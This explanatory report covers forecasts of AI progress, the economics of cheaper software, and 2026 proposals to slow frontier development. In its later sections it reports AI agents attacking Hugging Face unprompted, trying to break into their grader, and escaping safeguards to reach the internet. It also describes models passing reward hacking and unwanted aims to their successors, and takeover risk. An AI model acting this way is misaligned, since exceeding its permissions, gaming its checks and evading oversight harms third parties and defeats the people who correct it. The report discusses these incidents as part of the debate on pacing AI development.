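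Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with much earlier dates for two milestones beyond the automated coder. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027. The second is AI that can automate all white-collar work, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

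In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. He changed his mind mostly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed and that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical rate. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a pace that high by November had been less than 4 per cent.

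They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

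Research taste is skill at judging which experiments are worth running. The forecasters treat it as the main thing people still contribute, but there is little evidence on it. In August, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

February 2027 is the least reliable of these dates. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding the great majority of their model's runs, which had failed to predict the present. The remaining runs may match METR's estimate for the wrong reasons, and the group couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May.

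The other four rows aren't independent confirmations either, because most of them use Anthropic's own figures. If the true acceleration were only 1.3×, the low end of METR's range, AI's 80 per cent share of the increase would raise the pace to 1.24 times the old rate.

Others read the same assessment differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

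### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra reaches an even earlier date by assuming that the acceleration compounds. Better models would speed up Anthropic's researchers further, and the researchers would then produce the next models sooner. In that case, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

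A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's, shows how much the timing depends on how fast progress accelerates. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old rate, and count a year's worth of progress as what the old rate produced in a year. If each year's worth doubles the pace again, the first takes six months, the second takes three, and five take just under 12 months in total. If each speeds up progress by only 20 per cent, five take about 22 months. With no further acceleration, they take 30 months. Nobody knows how many years' worth of progress separate today's models from superintelligence.

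Cotra treats the compounding as conditional and calls the extrapolation naive. Her analysis also contains a reason for doubt. As the easy ideas run out, help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady, and it has to grow faster still for the pace to compound. METR's finding that the pace roughly doubled over a year doesn't settle whether AI's help grows that fast.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on whether the feedback loop could speed up with computing power held fixed, and Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period METR studied.

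### Slower forecasts and what they define

Surveyed experts still give dates decades away for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It reports a median date of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent, so their answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

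In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that the site's estimates have fallen from 50 years away to about five, even for questions that require the AI to be skilled with robots.

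The clearest evidence that definitions matter is a single 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which can explain some of the 69-year gap, though hardly all of it. Rewording a question about the same milestone moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2026 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a median of 2042.

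Different definitions can't explain why the AI Futures Project's forecasts for white-collar work are decades earlier than the expert panel's. The project's milestone requires AI to match top experts at virtually every intellectual task, which is at least as demanding as beating a 90th-percentile professional. Zvi and Lifland also disagree about 2027, although they are forecasting the same milestone from the same assessment. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

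The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether current growth will continue and what it will lead to. Toby Ord expects growth to slow appreciably from 2027. If horizons double every 131 days until the end of 2026 and once a year after that, they would still reach a working month at 50 per cent success by about April 2028, ten months later than without the slowdown. Someone who accepts that date can still believe AGI is decades away if they think the remaining work is very different from METR's tasks.

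### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of AGI can't be graded yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Shorter-range predictions can be. In 2025, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compared doubling every four months with doubling every seven, and its writer expected the faster rate to fit better. Starting both from GPT-5's horizon on METR's newer suite gives a direct test:

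| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 10 hours | 6.5 hours | 12 hours |
| April 2026 | 14 hours | 8 hours | at least 16 hours |

The faster rate came closer both times, but was slightly too slow. The February result alone can't rule out the slower rate because METR's intervals are too wide.

Greenblatt's forecasts have missed in both directions. He had thought that horizons might plausibly reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two on the suite METR then used. In response, he lowered his expectations of very fast progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He called 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 unlikely, and thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking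 breakthrough. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. He has since acknowledged another large error. He had expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be only about four times longer than on METR's suite, rather than 20 times.

Expert panels have tended to predict slower AI progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These short-range errors make the panel's date for AGI harder to trust, though it could still be right if the benchmarks leave out the hardest parts of a job.

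*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, at least until November. Its timeline was also faster than its authors' own median forecasts. When they graded it against events, an early result was that progress was moving at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, which drives the plot, was at only 17 per cent of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80 per cent of the predicted level, had since overtaken it.

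In August, the AI Futures Project raised its grade for actual progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Uplift was still well behind the other measures, partly because the group now thinks it overestimated uplift at the scenario's starting date. In the scenario, the automated coder arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of that pace, it would arrive after 28 months, in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent it would arrive in early 2028.

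The scenario's details were partly accurate. It put China's best models about six months behind, and an analysis using the Epoch index found a gap of about seven months. But in the scenario China merges its AI projects into a single national effort, which had not happened, and the public had paid less attention to AI than predicted. The scenario also gave OpenBrain better security than real companies have. The group considers those companies unable to secure themselves against their own AI agents.

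Three months after that grade, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two assessments can both be right, because the August grade averaged many measures and the November calculation covered only the speed of research at one company. On task length, the scenario still looks too fast. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in the scenario, agents would by now be completing months-long tasks. He cites an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's index, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

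Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to define the prediction precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

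## What automated software development would change

Software should become much cheaper to make if AI takes over most of the work of writing it. The effect on developers depends largely on how much more software people want at the lower price.

### How demand responds to cheaper software

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is ε and the price falls to a fraction *P* of its old level, the quantity sold changes by a factor of *P*^(−ε) and total spending by *P*^(1−ε). For software that becomes ten times cheaper, this gives:

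| Price elasticity | Software bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

If the price of software fell to a ninth of its current level and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, people would use three times as much software but spend only a third as much on it, so the industry could support far fewer developers at today's wages. At an elasticity of 1.5, spending would triple, but developers could still lose out because AI companies and data centres would take part of the money. If wages fell from 80 per cent of the cost of software to 20 per cent, total pay would drop by a quarter even though spending had tripled.

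The elasticity probably varies with the kind of software. A company that has a payroll system won't buy another because prices fall, but a small laboratory that runs on spreadsheets might commission its first custom program. The flat app downloads that Demirer and colleagues found suggest weak demand for extra phone apps. But a survey of executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, suggests that firms gain from AI mainly through innovation and higher demand, and less through cutting costs. The survey covers all uses of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about software.

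Buyers haven't yet seen software prices fall much. US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. A software company whose costs fall can also keep the savings as profit until a competitor undercuts it.

### The work that remains slow

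Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, deploy it without breaking other systems, and take responsibility if it fails. As writing code takes less time and money, these tasks make up a larger share of both. Review had already become a bottleneck at the company that He et al. studied.

An essay on the blog survival8 (2026) illustrates the problem with the phone, a product of Moore's law. A phone has roughly a hundred million times as many transistors as a 1970s computer, but an economist who owns one isn't a hundred million times more productive. The phone does the calculations almost instantly, but the economist still has to choose the question and the data.

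Taking responsibility for software may be the hardest of these tasks to speed up. A company can have an AI system review code, but it can't make that system legally liable for a faulty medical device. The person who approves the device's software has to understand it well enough to answer for it. If ten engineers can each properly check five changes a day, the company can release 50 checked changes a day, whether its agents write 60 or 6,000. It could release more by checking only the riskiest changes closely, so the limit depends partly on how much risk it accepts.

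The survival8 essay also argues that work AI can't do becomes scarce and so pays well. Developers who can judge a design might earn more even as demand for routine coding falls. Beginners are worse off, because routine coding is much of what they can offer and how they learn to judge designs. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not those it helps most.

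### Employment and productivity so far

Young workers seem to be the most affected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement.

It's hard to tell how much of that gap AI caused. Many of the exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from home, so the gap could also widen if employers became less willing to train new staff remotely. Employers might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case the gap would partly reflect those expectations. Carollo and colleagues describe the labour-market effects as "small and somewhat mixed". They accept that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is still to come.

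They also find only small effects on national productivity. American productivity growth has picked up, but they attribute this mainly to changes that began before generative AI spread. The economist Alex Imas disagrees. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he interpreted a large upward revision of the official figures as a sign of gains from AI.

A rough calculation reported in Mint shows why the figures are hard to interpret. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the share of American working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent. If AI made that extra 1.6 per cent of hours 15 to 30 per cent more productive, national productivity would rise by about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. This assumes people put all the time they save to good use. Changes in immigration and investment can easily hide an effect of that size or produce a similar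 one.

AI use and the models' abilities have both grown since then. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the other autumn models came out. Their results are therefore good evidence that economic effects lag behind capability, but weak evidence about how large those effects will become.

Part of the lag comes from the time firms need to reorganise. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, but much more decades later when they redesigned their floor plans. Self-reported gains may also exceed real ones. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger productivity improvements than their firms' figures showed, much like the developers in METR's first trial.

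### Whether growth could reach double digits

Some people at AI companies expect much larger effects soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) dispute three such predictions. They suggest thinking first about how rich a country would become and only then about its growth rate:

| Prediction | Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years at that rate |
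|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | about 2× |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–15% | 4–8× |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | 30% | 51× |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | 100% | 33,000× |

Moll and Imas are optimistic about AI's capabilities, and they agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra machines can produce. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on whatever firms automate. Firms have to invest, and someone has to buy the output. AI-driven cyberattacks mustn't destroy much of the value. Automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

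The assumption about spending matters for software. Suppose software makes up 3 per cent of an economy and its output grows tenfold in a decade, or 26 per cent a year. At first, that adds only about 0.8 percentage points a year to economic growth. If the price elasticity of demand is below 1, software's share of spending then shrinks, and so does its contribution to growth. Double-digit economic growth would therefore require AI to transform much more than the software industry.

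Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which AI has a much larger effect. Growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of economically useful tasks, and can exceed 30 per cent a year once it has automated roughly half to 70 per cent. This doesn't directly contradict Moll and Imas, who mostly question how soon AI could automate that many tasks and whether the model's other conditions would hold.

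The history of automation is a reason for caution. In a set of slides, the economist Charles Jones notes that American growth per person stayed at about 2 per cent a year through 150 years of automation, including electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Those inventions may have only kept growth from slowing. None of them could do research by itself, however, so the comparison is weakest for the assumption about automated research, which depends on the same feedback loop whose strength economists have been unable to measure.

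Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would win even if it reached 14 per cent, so the bet tests the extreme predictions rather than their own baseline.

### Less time to test each model

The feedback loop could change AI development well before it shows up in national statistics. If models improve faster, developers have less time to find out what each model might do before the next one arrives.

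METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement was 1.9 times the old one. At that pace, an improvement that used to take six months takes just over three. If a set of safety tests takes two months, the time left to act on the results before that improvement arrives falls from four months to about one. Companies can run some tests faster by using more computers, but some problems appear only after weeks of use, and outside experts still need time to investigate. METR's assessment took two and a half months.

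AI systems that help build their successors could also pass on their faults. Suppose a model writes the program that scores its successor's practice tasks, and the program accepts code that cheats on the tests. Reinforcement learning then rewards cheating, so the successor cheats more and may later write an even more lenient scoring program. A model could also pass on an unwanted aim if that aim influenced the example answers its successor learns from. A more capable model might even preserve its aims deliberately.

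This is an argument about what could happen, but the agents that cheated on PostTrainBench have already shown some of the behaviour it requires.

Faster development gives people less time to catch such faults. If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of six generations will. Six generations take three years at two a year but only 18 months at four a year, so people have half as long to find and remove the flaw, and by then many later models may have inherited it.

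### How companies responded in 2026

According to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement calling for a slower pace, by 28 July. Of these, 267 signed anonymously.

That month, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They had also tried to break into the program that graded them. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training of its frontier models on 18 August and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

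In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave that attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

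He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal for outside evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei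 acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

Amodei also asked Congress for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, and regulators could block a model that failed mandatory tests. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei didn't propose values for these thresholds.

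OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

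Both proposals need a measure of capability, which has no natural unit. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A value of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Companies could compare perplexity scores only if they tested their models on the same text and kept it out of their training data. Perplexity could also miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it is a doubtful measure of how dangerous an agent is.

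### How much a waiting period would slow development

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them:

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
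|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10× | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has little downside while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but the downside grows if the feedback loop strengthens. The rule also limits how fast the loop can run. A 90-day wait allows at most about four successive models a year to each help build the next, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26, far more than any company manages today.

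Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that full self-improvement might reach a critical level after only six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add at most 12 weeks in total. Waits of 90 days could add up to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

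### Objections to slowing down

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the delay. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, as a risk to investors. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. But Anthropic also decides which research is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety work.

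Embedded evaluators could check such claims if companies gave them enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

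A company that voluntarily delays its work risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A federal law would bind all the American companies but not their Chinese rivals, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect that lead. The investment company Invesco doubted in September that any slowdown would last, because President Trump had dismissed the fears behind it and Anthropic hadn't changed its plans to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure.

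Others fear that regulation would mainly protect the companies asking for it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that established companies would write the rules and that nobody would restrain the regulators. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this complaint by exempting smaller companies, but a new company would face the rules as soon as it caught up with the leaders, who can better afford to comply.

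If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it would also harm people who need new treatments. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, gives this as one reason for rejecting a full pause. Another is the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead.

Some critics want more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei replies that he believes companies can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out in time if it were wrong.
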